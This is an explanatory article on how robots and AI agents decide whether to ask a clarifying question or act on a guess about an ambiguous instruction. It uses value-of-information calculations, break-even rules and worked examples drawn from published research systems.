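# When Robots and AI Agents Should Ask About an Instruction Instead of Guessing

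## Unclear instructions and the ways an agent can respond

A person points at a desk and tells a household robot, "Put the papers away." The papers could belong in the desk drawer or on the bookshelf, and the instruction doesn't specify which. The robot can pick a place and start moving, ask first, or pick a place and rely on the person to object if it's wrong. Software agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing code on someone's behalf) face the same choice whenever a request leaves something open. Wrong guesses and questions both burden the person, so the agent has to judge which would be the greater burden in a given case.

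### Interpretations and beliefs

An interpretation is one of the things the person may have meant by the instruction. "Put the papers away" has at least two interpretations, since the papers could go in a drawer or on a shelf. The person wasn't necessarily careless, because anyone who lives in the house might know where papers go, even though the robot doesn't. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), a project on a robot that tidies rooms, starts from the observation that one person keeps shirts in a drawer, another on shelves and a third on hangers.

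Whether an instruction is unclear depends on what else the agent knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine a single sequence of actions. The same words can therefore be clear in one home and unclear in another. For example, a robot told to move "the papers" may not need to ask anything if it saw the person put yesterday's papers in the drawer. The definition also implies that a doubt is harmless if it doesn't change what the agent does. The robot may not know whether "the papers" includes the envelope clipped to them, but it will move the envelope with them either way.

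Researchers classify unclear instructions in different ways, and their terms are inconsistent. In *LHAW*, a study of software agents on long workplace tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate semantic ambiguity, where each of several readings gives a complete answer, from underspecification, where the task can't succeed without a missing piece of information. This use of "underspecification" is narrower than the definition above. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between ambiguity and vagueness in engineering requirements. For example, a requirement that a signal "should decrease" is vague because it gives no amount. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) add contradiction, as when a request for figures on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

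These distinctions matter less to the decision to ask than they might seem to, because each kind of unclear instruction leaves the agent with more than one possible interpretation. A missing number has many, one for each value the person might have had in mind. A contradiction has at least two, depending on which half the person would give up. The number of interpretations does affect how likely a guess is to be right. A random choice between drawer and shelf is right half the time, while a random choice of an unstated number is almost always wrong.

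The agent usually has some evidence about which interpretation is right. Its belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible interpretations, for instance 70 percent for the drawer and 30 percent for the shelf. These probabilities change with evidence such as the kind of paper, the state of the shelf, and what the person did last week. The TidyBot system collects some of this evidence before the robot starts. The user types in a few placements (yellow shirts in the drawer, dark purple shirts in the closet), and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, condenses them into a rule, such as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. Wu and colleagues prefer this to the older practice of having the person specify a place for every object, which they call tedious. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) takes a more direct approach, in which a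 language model scores each behaviour available to the robot, from 0 for one that completely contradicts the instruction to 1 for the only feasible one.

An agent's belief can also leave out the right answer. If the agent assigns probability only to the drawer and the shelf, those probabilities can't show that the person meant the recycling bin.

Some systems translate the command into a formal specification before they plan any movement, often in a temporal logic, whose formulas state what must happen and in what order or by what time. Formulas are built from simple propositions about the robot and its surroundings, such as one in *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which deals with delivery robots, that is true when the robot picks up box 1. Each interpretation of the command is then a candidate formula, such as "at some point the papers are in the drawer" or "at some point the papers are on the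 shelf". *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The robot may cross A on its way to B if "while avoiding A" applies only to C, but not if the phrase applies to the whole command. The method keeps both formulas and gives each a plausibility score, which the system can rescale into a probability, so the output amounts to a belief over formulas. A system that commits to one formula too early may satisfy it and still do something the person didn't want. In *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), the system chooses among the candidates through a dialogue with the user.

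### The possible responses

With more than one interpretation still open, the robot at the desk has five broad options.

- It can guess, which means acting on one interpretation without asking although others remain possible. It puts the papers in the drawer and goes on to the next job.
- It can ask a clarifying question, a question about what the person meant, before it acts: "Drawer or shelf?"
- It can make a confirmation request, which asks the person to approve one specific action before the robot carries it out: "Shall I put these in the drawer?"
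- It can act and accept correction. A correction is what the person says or does after a wrong action to put it right, such as "No, the shelf", or simply moving the papers.
- It can take a safe default, an available action whose loss is small under every interpretation. Here that might be a neat pile on the corner of the desk.

The idea of choosing among such responses by weighing their benefits and drawbacks is older than language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user could correct a wrong guess with a small edit before saving the appointment. When LookOut couldn't identify the day with confidence, it showed the whole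 week, which is a safe default in the sense above. Horvitz recommends this approach in general because "doing less", but doing it correctly, spares the user the work of undoing mistakes.

A robot that guesses may start with the same action as one that accepts correction, but accepting correction involves giving the person a good chance to notice a mistake. If the robot says "I've put the papers in the drawer," the person can correct it within seconds, whereas after a silent guess the correction may come days later, when somebody needs the papers. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on software agents that research a topic and write up the results, makes the same distinction in classifying their responses to incomplete requests. An agent may ask, state an assumption and proceed, or answer as if the request had been complete, which gives the user no warning that there was anything to correct.

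Clarifying questions and confirmation requests are harder to separate in practice, and some papers don't distinguish them. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents on incomplete tasks, counts both requests for information and requests for permission as clarification. The distinction is useful because the answers give the robot different amounts of information. If it asks where to put something, "the shelf" tells it what to do, but if it asks whether to use the drawer, "no" rules out only the drawer, and a robot with three places in mind must ask again. A confirmation request can, however, catch a bad action even when the instruction was clear, because the person sees what is about to happen. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes an early relative of the confirmation request, in which the robot works out what must be true of its surroundings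 for the task to succeed and asks the user to approve those assumptions.

A yes-or-no question can still be a clarifying question. In *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asks a household robot to bring "the vase Anna gifted me" to the user's bedroom. The robot asks whether a particular vase in the living room is the one from Anna, and which of four bedrooms belongs to the user. The first question clarifies the instruction because it concerns what the user meant and doesn't seek approval for a movement. The robot could not have answered it by looking at the vase.

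*PARAssist* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that service robots have mainly dealt with ambiguous requests by asking. The robot in *CIRRA* (2026) asks only when it detects ambiguity, and it offers a short list of possible interpretations with its question. The list includes only actions the robot can perform and places that exist in the home. A list is easy to answer, but as mentioned earlier, if the recycling bin isn't on it, the person has to think of it unprompted. The need to ask may also arise only after work has begun, as when the robot finds the drawer full. Trinh and colleagues build their test of software agents around gaps of this sort, which appear as the agent explores.

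An agent can also refuse an instruction, but refusal mostly addresses problems other than ambiguity. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) considers a robot that must execute, ask or refuse. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt, so the robot should ask which one. The robot should refuse an instruction that it has no tool for, or that breaks a safety rule, however clearly the person phrased it.

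### What each response costs, and who pays

The loss from a wrong guess is everything that follows from acting on the wrong interpretation. For the papers, the loss is usually small, since someone looks in the wrong place, then finds the papers and moves them. The loss can also fall on people who didn't give the instruction. A housemate may have to search for the papers, and when a software agent sends a report to the wrong team, part of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the agent. Accepting correction keeps the loss down, but it leaves the person to check the agent's work and deal with any errors.

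The question cost is the time, attention and delay that a question imposes on the person. Pu and colleagues divide the cost of clarification into interruption (the person must turn away from other work and back again), latency (the task stops until the reply arrives) and trust (too many questions reduce the user's confidence). The person bears this cost whether or not the agent would have guessed right. A confirmation request has the same kind of cost, and a "no" may lead to another round of questions. Asking also doesn't always lead to a correct action. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that a question that is hard to answer can lead to a wrong or uncertain reply, and then to more questions.

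Delay counts against both asking and guessing. A robot that asks has to wait for an answer, and one that guesses wrong may have to undo and repeat the task. A question that holds the robot up for a minute may save ten minutes of rework, or it may delay a job that would have gone well anyway. The wait matters less if the robot can do other work in the meantime, such as sweeping the floor.

A safe default shifts work back to the person. Leaving the papers in a neat pile does no harm under either interpretation, but the person still has to put them away, so a robot that always did this would be of little use. Doing nothing is safe only when waiting does little harm.

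The agent suffers none of these losses, so someone has to build them into its decisions in a common unit. In Derner's method, the robot's operator does this with a table. The default table assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 to carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. Derner presents these figures as preferences, not measurements, and another operator could reasonably choose others.

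### Over-asking and under-asking

Over-asking means asking when the answer is not worth the trouble of getting it. Suppose the papers are last week's newspapers, the drawer and the shelf are an arm's length apart, and the person is on the phone. The robot may have no idea where newspapers go, but interrupting the call would be worse than putting a newspaper in the wrong place.

Under-asking means guessing when it would have been better to ask. Suppose the papers are now tax forms that an accountant will collect in ten minutes, and the owner is standing beside the robot, free to answer a question. The robot puts the forms in the drawer without asking. The owner, who meant the shelf, tells the accountant to look there, and they have to search for the forms, which one short question would have prevented.

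Both labels apply to the agent's decision at the time it was made, regardless of the outcome. An agent that silently guesses that the tax forms belong in the drawer has under-asked, even if the guess is right. Trinh and colleagues criticize tests that score only the finished work, because an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same mark as one that asked. They also criticize asking too many questions, since an agent that asks its user fifty questions over one task is slower than doing the work by hand.

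An agent can also ask too many questions because it lacks knowledge about the world. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of kitchen tasks for robots, includes instructions that seem ambiguous but that people can easily follow using what they know about kitchen safety. A person asked to heat soup, with a metal bowl and a ceramic one on the counter, doesn't ask which to use. A robot without that knowledge is genuinely unsure, but its question still annoys the person who has to answer it.

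### The three quantities behind the decision

The agent received the same instruction for the newspapers and the tax forms, and could have held the same belief about what the user wanted. But the two cases differed in how severe a mistake would be and how much of the user's time and effort a question would take. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) say the choice between asking and acting should depend on both of these factors and on how unsure the agent is about what the user wants. Their example is a request to "book a flight to London", which leaves open the budget, the departure time and the tolerance for layovers. Asking about all of these would exhaust most people's patience, but booking at once could leave the user with a ticket they can't use.

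Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when a robot should ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes a person telling a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when several bowls are on the counter and one is metal. The robot might be just as unsure as it was about the newspapers, but a wrong choice could ruin the microwave or start a fire. The action would then be irreversible, meaning that its effects could not be undone, or only with far more trouble than asking would take, so correction would come too late. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence falls below 80 percent" treats the bowl and the newspapers alike, and ignores whether the person is in the kitchen or asleep upstairs.

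High stakes alone aren't enough reason to ask either, because a question helps only if some possible answer would change what the robot does. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the improvement an agent can expect from hearing the answer before it chooses. The agent should ask when that value exceeds the burden of asking.

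## How to calculate whether a question is worth asking

A robot can calculate whether to ask or guess if it measures the loss from a wrong guess and the burden of a question in the same unit. For the papers on the desk, that unit can be minutes of the person's time. To use illustrative figures, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 80 percent to the drawer being the right place and 20 percent to the shelf. The person would spend ten minutes finding and moving misplaced papers, but half a minute answering "Drawer or shelf?"

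### The break-even rule

Let *e* be the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the loss from asking. If the robot guesses, it chooses the drawer, and the expected loss is *eL* = 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, the papers go to the right place and the only loss is *c*, half a minute. The answer is therefore worth 2 minutes, and asking saves the person 1.5 minutes on average.

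Usually, though, asking wastes half a minute of the person's time, because four times in five the answer is "drawer", where the papers were going anyway. When the answer is "shelf", as it is one time in five, asking saves the person nine and a half minutes.

Asking is better than guessing when *eL* > *c*, or equivalently when

*e* > *c*/*L*.

Asking and guessing are equally good when the chance of a wrong guess equals *c*/*L*, the break-even error probability. Here it is 0.5/10, or 5 percent, so the robot should ask if it is less than 95 percent sure of the drawer and guess if it is more sure than that.

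With two interpretations and equal losses, *e* can't exceed one half, because the robot picks the more likely interpretation. A question is therefore never worth asking if the loss from asking is more than half of *L*, however unsure the robot is. In the earlier example, asking about the newspapers isn't worth it if interrupting the phone call wastes a minute and a misplaced newspaper wastes half a minute. The rule for deciding whether to ask stays the same with more than two interpretations, provided that all wrong guesses are equally bad and the answer identifies the right interpretation. The error probability is then one minus the probability of the most likely interpretation, and it can be close to 1 when the instruction leaves out a number.

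Because the break-even point depends on *L*, a single confidence threshold can't suit every task. Dong and colleagues gave software agents two guessing games that deducted 0.05 points for each question. A correct guess earned 1 point in the animal game and 10 points in the disease game. For a question that would settle the answer, the break-even error probability is therefore 5 percent in the animal game and 0.5 percent in the disease game. In the example they describe, the agent that calculated the value of its questions kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

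Subtracting *c* from *eL* assumes that the two are comparable. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a founding text on deciding whether to gather more information, set two conditions for this. The cost of gathering information and the consequences of the final act must add up in a common unit, and each extra unit must matter as much as the last over the range involved. The unit doesn't have to be money. In one of their examples, a clinic director considering a new drug uses the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of adopting it and the loss from running another trial. For a nuisance with no obvious price, they suggest finding out what the decision maker would pay to avoid it. A robot's owner could similarly decide how many minutes of searching would be as bad as one interruption.

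### Wrong answers, missing answers and corrections

The answer may be wrong because the person misspeaks or the robot mishears. Suppose this happens with probability *r*, whichever place the person meant. A robot that follows the answer then puts the papers in the wrong place with probability *r* instead of *e*, so the answer is worth (*e* − *r*)*L* when *e* is greater than *r*. With *r* at 5 percent, the answer about the papers is worth 1.5 minutes instead of 2. The break-even error probability becomes *r* + *c*/*L*, so it doubles to 10 percent.

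When *e* is smaller than *r*, the answer is worth nothing, because the robot should stick to its guess whatever it hears. Suppose it is 97 percent sure of the drawer and hears "shelf". Either the person meant the shelf and the robot heard correctly (0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285), or the person meant the drawer and the answer was wrong (0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485). The drawer is still more likely, at 63 percent. In practice the robot might ask again, but based on that one answer it should use the drawer.

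People may also leave a question unanswered. Suppose they answer a share *a* of the robot's questions, and the robot acts on its guess when they don't. If the question cost is the same whether or not they answer, asking is worth *aeL* before subtracting *c*, and the break-even error probability is *c*/(*aL*). When people answer half of the questions, the break-even probability rises from 5 to 10 percent. The measured share of questions that people answer, called the compliance rate, varies with the setting. With both complications together, the break-even probability is *r* + *c*/(*aL*), or 15 percent for the papers. The robot with a 20 percent chance of error should still ask, but the expected gain falls from 1.5 minutes to 15 seconds.

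The calculation for missing answers assumes that silence provides no information and that an unanswered question burdens the person as much as an answered one. Someone who ignores a question may lose only a few seconds, in which case *c* should be the average burden across answered and unanswered questions.

Being able to correct a mistake quickly reduces *L*. If the robot announces "I've put the papers in the drawer" and the person can say "No, the shelf" at once, a wrong guess may waste one minute instead of ten. Asking first would then save only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 minutes on average, less than the time lost by asking, so the robot should guess and announce what it did. But if an unnoticed mistake still wastes ten minutes, guessing is better only when the person would catch the mistake at least five times in six.

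Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build this comparison into a system called REVOIR, which also counts the correction that may follow an action as a source of information. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. When the user could not correct the final answer, a version of REVOIR based on a small language model asked between about two and six questions per conversation, depending on how long a message the user was assumed to tolerate. When the user could correct it, the total number of questions and corrections was between two and four, and the answers were about as good. All the other methods in that test produced more questions and corrections in total once corrections were possible.

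### The general definition

The break-even rule covers the case where every wrong guess is equally bad. The general method works for any set of actions and losses. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe it for experiments, but a question to a person can take the place of the experiment. For each possible answer, the agent works out what it would believe after hearing that answer, which action would then be best, and what loss to expect from that action. It averages these losses, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and compares the average with the loss it expects if it acts without asking.

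Write *V*(*b*) for the expected result of the best action under belief *b*. The value of information of a question is

Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(*b* after answer *y*) − *V*(*b* now),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the probability of each. The agent should ask if this exceeds *c*. Dong and colleagues use the same definition and have their agent pick the question with the largest surplus over its cost. The term isn't entirely standard. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply it to the first part of the formula alone, the expected result after the answer, and compare that with the value of acting in a separate step. The resulting decision is the same.

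The definition also gives a value to questions that remove only some of the uncertainty. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 80 percent to the drawer and 10 percent each to the shelf and the recycling bin, and a wrong guess still wastes 10 minutes. Guessing the drawer loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average. The clarifying question "Where do these go?" prevents that loss, so it is worth 2 minutes. The confirmation request "Shall I put these in the drawer?" gets a "yes" 80 percent of the time, and the robot then makes no mistake. After a "no", it must guess between the shelf and the bin, with an expected loss of 5 minutes. The average loss after the request is therefore 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute, which is 1 minute less than without it, so the request is worth 1 minute.

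The one-step calculation gives the confirmation request a net gain of 0.5 minutes, which is too low if the robot can ask again. After a "no", a second question is worth the half minute it takes. A robot that plans for it can expect to spend 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 minutes on questions and avoid the whole 2 minutes of expected loss, for a net gain of 1.4 minutes. REVOIR plans only one step ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list among its limitations.

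### Why an answer can't hurt, and the most it can be worth

Not counting the time and effort of asking, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it hears. If the robot uses the drawer whatever the person says, its expected loss is still 2 minutes, the same as if it hadn't asked. Choosing the best action after each answer can only keep the expected loss the same or reduce it.

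The argument relies on the fact that when an agent reasons correctly about evidence, its belief after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, equals its current belief. In the example, the robot starts with a 20 percent belief in the shelf, and answers are wrong 5 percent of the time. It has a 23 percent chance of hearing "shelf", which would raise that belief to about 83 percent, and a 77 percent chance of hearing "drawer", which would lower it to about 1 percent. The weighted average is still 20 percent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the general proof and trace the idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. They also show that an agent gains nothing from an answer that doesn't affect its action.

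The proof depends on conditions that real agents can break. One condition is that asking must not change the available actions or their results. If the accountant leaves while the robot is waiting to hear where the tax forms go, the calculation should count that harm against asking. The agent must also give the answer the right weight. The robot that was 97 percent sure of the drawer has an expected loss of 0.3 minutes if it guesses, but 0.5 minutes if it obeys every answer and 5 percent of answers are wrong.

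A third condition is that the agent must be able to find the best action once it knows more. REVOIR has a language model propose actions and picks the best of the proposals, so it can miss a good one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a limit on the average loss from this. In the simplest case, each proposal independently fails to be the best action with probability *δ*, and the worst action is *D* worse than the best. With *K* proposals, the average loss is then at most *D* × *δ*^*K*. If *δ* is 30 percent and *D* is ten minutes, the limit with one proposal is 3 minutes, which is more than the answer about the papers is worth. With five proposals, it is about a second and a half.

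The idea of regret also gives an upper limit on what an answer can be worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer call regret "opportunity loss" and define it as the difference between the result of the best action, given the true state of affairs, and the result of the action taken. If the robot used the drawer, regret is zero if the person meant the drawer and ten minutes if they meant the shelf. Any effort the right action would also have needed cancels out. *L* in the break-even rule is a regret in this sense.

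Their algebra shows that the expected result of any experiment, ignoring its cost, equals *U* minus the expected regret that remains, where *U* is the expected result for someone who always learns the truth before acting. This also holds when there is no experiment, so acting now falls short of *U* by exactly the expected regret of acting now. Full information would close that gap, so its value equals that expected regret. For the papers, this is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, the same figure as before.

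A question can at most reveal the whole truth, so its value can't exceed the agent's expected regret. If expected regret is smaller than the smallest loss that asking any question would cause, the agent can act without working out what it might ask. Raiffa and Schlaifer similarly use opportunity loss to set an upper limit on how large a sample could be worth collecting.

### Reducing uncertainty is a different aim

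Many methods choose questions by how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty, usually measured as entropy in bits. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain. With two possible interpretations, it peaks at one bit when they are equally likely. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. This calculation uses only the probabilities and doesn't account for what the agent will do with them.

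A question can therefore be as informative as possible and still be worthless. Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to "visit the mail room and the lab". One candidate formula requires the mail room first and the lab second, while the other allows either order. The robot finds them equally plausible, so asking which is right would yield one bit of information, the most that any yes-or-no question can. But if the only way into the lab is through the mail room, the robot must visit the mail room first. The same route is then best under both formulas, so the question is worth nothing. If the lab had its own entrance and were closer to the robot, the same question could be worth asking, because being allowed to start with the lab might shorten the route.

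A system that translates commands into formulas can check whether a question is worth asking by planning for each candidate formula separately. If one plan is best under all of them, the system has no reason to ask which formula is right.

Unreliable answers can also reduce uncertainty without being worth anything. For the robot that is 97 percent sure of the drawer and mishears 5 percent of answers, one answer removes on average more than half of the entropy in its belief. The answer is still worth nothing, because the robot should use the drawer whichever answer it hears. By contrast, suppose a robot is 98 percent sure where the tax forms go, but a mistake would waste 300 minutes. A reliable answer provides only about 0.14 bits of information but is worth 6 minutes.

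Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show how the two aims are related. In their formulas, the value of a question equals its expected information gain if the agent is rewarded for certainty (the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true interpretation) instead of for completing the task, and if asking carries no penalty. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore acts as if the person wanted it to be certain, whether or not certainty improves the work.

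They also compared the two aims in practice by building a version of REVOIR that pursued information gain but was otherwise much the same, including a penalty for long messages. One language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and another played the user. With a small language model and the setting most tolerant of long messages, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.553, while the information-gain version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. With a stronger model, the information-gain version and a method that asked until entropy fell below a set level gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Because quality differed so little, the case for value over information gain rests mainly on the number of questions. The tests used simulated users, so they can't show how much the extra questions would have bothered real people.

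One practical advantage of information gain is that nobody has to specify losses. It may be a reasonable substitute when the losses are unknown but roughly equal and questions take little time or effort. However, it gives no natural stopping point, because another question can nearly always add a little certainty.

### Horvitz's thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

An agent that offers help without an instruction can also choose to do nothing. Horvitz analysed this case for LookOut, the email program that decided whether to open the user's calendar. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants to schedule something. Each option has one value if the user does and another if the user doesn't, so its expected value, plotted against *p*, is a straight line between those two values. The program should choose the option whose line is highest at the given *p*.

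Horvitz uses symbols for the values. The figures below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Option | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the program couldn't ask, there would be a single threshold at *p* = 2/3, where acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. Adding the question creates two thresholds. The expected value of doing nothing is 1 − 0.5*p*, which falls below the 0.9 expected from asking once *p* exceeds 20 percent. The expected value of opening the calendar is *p*, which exceeds 0.9 above 90 percent. The program should therefore do nothing below 20 percent, ask between 20 and 90 percent, and act above 90 percent.

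Both thresholds follow from the break-even rule. Asking loses 0.1. Doing nothing has probability *p* of being a mistake that loses 0.5, so it breaks even with asking when *p* is 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent. Opening the calendar has probability 1 − *p* of being a mistake that loses 1, so it breaks even when 1 − *p* is 0.1/1, or 10 percent, which makes *p* 90 percent. The range in which the program should ask is not centered on 50 percent because an unwanted calendar is worse here than a missed chance to help.

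If the penalty for asking doubles to 0.2, the range for asking narrows to between 40 and 80 percent. At one third, the range disappears, and the program should switch directly from doing nothing to acting at *p* = 2/3. Horvitz's graph is slightly more general because it lets the value of asking depend on whether the user wanted the service.

The values also depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A large screen lowers it, because an unneeded window is less likely to cover the user's work. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut's users could change its default values or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that a threshold set directly still implies a judgment about how good or bad the outcomes are.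 In the example above, a user who sets the threshold for acting at 90 percent has in effect judged a question to be one tenth as bad as an unwanted calendar.

### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured *c* and *L* for most instructions, so a rule based on them may be less precise than it looks. This matters less if the estimates can be far off without changing the decision. The table shows the break-even error probability for the papers when each input is ten times smaller or larger than first estimated.

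| Question cost | *L* = 1 minute | *L* = 10 minutes | *L* = 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 minutes | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 minutes | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 minutes | never ask | 50% | 5% |

The robot's chance of error is 20 percent, so it should ask in six of the nine cases. Only the ratio of *c* to *L* matters, which is why the same 5 percent appears three times along the diagonal. An agent that overestimates both by the same factor therefore makes the same decisions as one with correct estimates. In the middle case, the robot should ask unless asking actually takes more than 2 minutes (four times the estimate) or a mistake loses less than 2.5 minutes (a quarter of the estimate). A robot with a 6 percent chance of error has far less room for bad estimates, because it should no longer ask if asking takes just over 0.6 minutes.

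When *eL* is close to *c*, the wrong choice does little harm, because the person loses only the difference between them. Large errors in estimating *L* matter more, and underestimating it can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the robot thinks a mistake would waste 10 minutes when it would really waste 1. It asks, and the person loses 0.3 minutes more on average than if it had guessed. If it thinks a mistake would waste 1 minute when it would really waste 10, it guesses, and the person loses 1.5 minutes more on average than if it had asked. An unnecessary question wastes at most *c*, but guessing when the robot should have asked can waste many times that. This is a reason to lean towards asking when the loss is very uncertain, though an agent that does so on every small task will take up a lot of someone's day.

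A robot that skips the calculation still relies on guesses about *c* and *L*. The fixed 80 percent confidence rule mentioned earlier amounts to assuming that a mistake is always five times as bad as a question. Raiffa and Schlaifer similarly complained that statisticians regarded the conventional 5 and 95 percent levels with "superstitious awe". But they recommended formal analysis only for the parts of a decision where it would be worth the effort. A robot could follow this advice by checking whether the decision is the same at both ends of a plausible range for *c* and *L*, and refining the estimates only if it isn't.

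The error probability is also an estimate, and an overconfident robot can choose wrongly even with exact values for *c* and *L*. If it is 97 percent sure of the drawer but right only 80 percent of the time at that level of confidence, it will guess when it should ask. Dong and colleagues found that their language models' probabilities matched the facts reasonably well in the animal game and less well in medical diagnosis, where the experiment penalized mistakes ten times as heavily.

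Their results also show how imperfect estimates affect the final score. They varied the penalty for each question from 0.01 to 0.20 points and compared their method with the best of several simpler rules, tuned separately for each penalty. At the three lowest penalties, the value-of-information method scored up to 1.36 points higher than the best simpler rule. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, while the best simpler rule scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly would not, on average, do worse than one that never asked, since it would ask only when it expected to gain. The value-of-information agent knew the exact penalty, so the most likely explanation is that it overestimated what the answers would be worth.

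## How agents estimate the value of a question

The calculations so far assumed that the robot's probabilities and losses were known. A real agent has to estimate them from an instruction such as "Put the papers away" and whatever else it can see or remember. Recent systems mostly get them from a language model, which lists interpretations, estimates how likely each one is, and predicts the user's answer to a question by role-playing the user.

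### One decision, step by step

Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. use broadly the same procedure. In the example of the papers on the desk, which uses illustrative numbers, it has eight steps.

1. The robot proposes interpretations: the drawer, the shelf and the recycling bin.
2. It weights them. The kind of paper and the person's past habits suggest 60 percent for the drawer, 30 percent for the shelf and 10 percent for the bin.
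3. It proposes questions, here "Where do these go?" and "Do you still need these?"
4. It simulates the answers. Someone who meant the drawer or the shelf would still need the papers, and someone who meant the bin wouldn't.
5. It updates its belief for each simulated answer. After "Yes, I need them", the bin drops out, the drawer rises to 67 percent and the shelf to 33 percent.
6. It scores the best action under each updated belief. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, using the drawer after a "yes" loses 3.3 minutes on average, and using the bin after a "no" loses nothing.
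7. It averages over the answers and subtracts the question cost. Guessing now would lose 4 minutes on average. "Do you still need these?" reduces that to 3 minutes but takes half a minute to answer, so it gains 0.5 minutes. "Where do these go?" removes the whole loss for the same half minute, so it gains 3.5.
8. It asks the best question if the gain is above zero, and otherwise acts. Here it asks "Where do these go?"

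If the answer leaves some doubt, the robot goes through the steps again with the answer added to the conversation.

When REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, answers factual queries, a language model proposes five interpretations and five questions. The system simulates one answer for each of the 25 combinations before each decision. The model weights each interpretation by scoring how well it fits the conversation so far, from 0 to 10. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid using the probabilities that language models assign to text, because typos and text length can shift them even when the meaning stays the same. Dong and colleagues have the model state its probability estimates directly, and state them again after each simulated answer. They allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which keeps the set of possible answers small.

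A robot can make a similar calculation from a camera image. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) describes a robot that responds to speech combined with pointing. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, lists the objects the person may have meant and gives each a confidence score. The system combines these scores with the direction of the person's finger. Before acting, the robot may ask one yes-or-no question about a feature such as colour or position.

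Suppose this robot gives three cups probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent of being the one the person wants, and only the most likely cup is red. If it reaches for that cup without asking, it has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it asks "Is it the red one?", it will be right whenever the answer is "yes", and after a "no" it will choose the cup that had 30 percent. Asking therefore raises its chance of success to 50 + 30 = 80 percent. It should ask if the extra 30 percentage points, multiplied by the reward for success, exceed the penalty for asking.

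### Where the estimates go wrong

If the robot's list leaves out the recycling bin, none of the simulated people mean the bin, and a question that would have brought it up seems to have no value. REVOIR reduces this risk by revising its list after each reply. Lu and colleagues' robot deliberately shortens its list to the fewest candidates that cover 90 percent of the probability, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 100 percent. If one candidate has 92 percent, it is the only one left, and the robot treats it as certain. The robot therefore acts whenever a candidate is above 90 percent, however severe a mistake would be.

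The weights can be wrong even when the list is complete. Lu and colleagues note that vision-language models can be overconfident, but they don't adjust the confidence scores to match how often the model is right, because this would take a huge dataset. Overconfidence leads a robot to guess when it should ask.

The agent simulates answers using a model of the user, which may not match the real person. A robot might expect "the shelf" in reply to "Where do these go?", but the person might say "where they usually go". The question then takes as much of the person's time as the robot expected but tells the robot little. Lu and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, which makes questions look more valuable than they are.

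Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested one such mismatch by having the simulated user brush off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's model of the user didn't allow for. When users couldn't correct the final answer, REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods compared. However, a brush-off is easy to recognise. A confident wrong answer would be a harder test, because the agent would update its belief in the wrong direction.

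The robot also can't ask a good question that it never proposed. Because REVOIR uses the same language model to propose and score actions, a mistaken idea about the user can affect both the proposals and the scores without being noticed.

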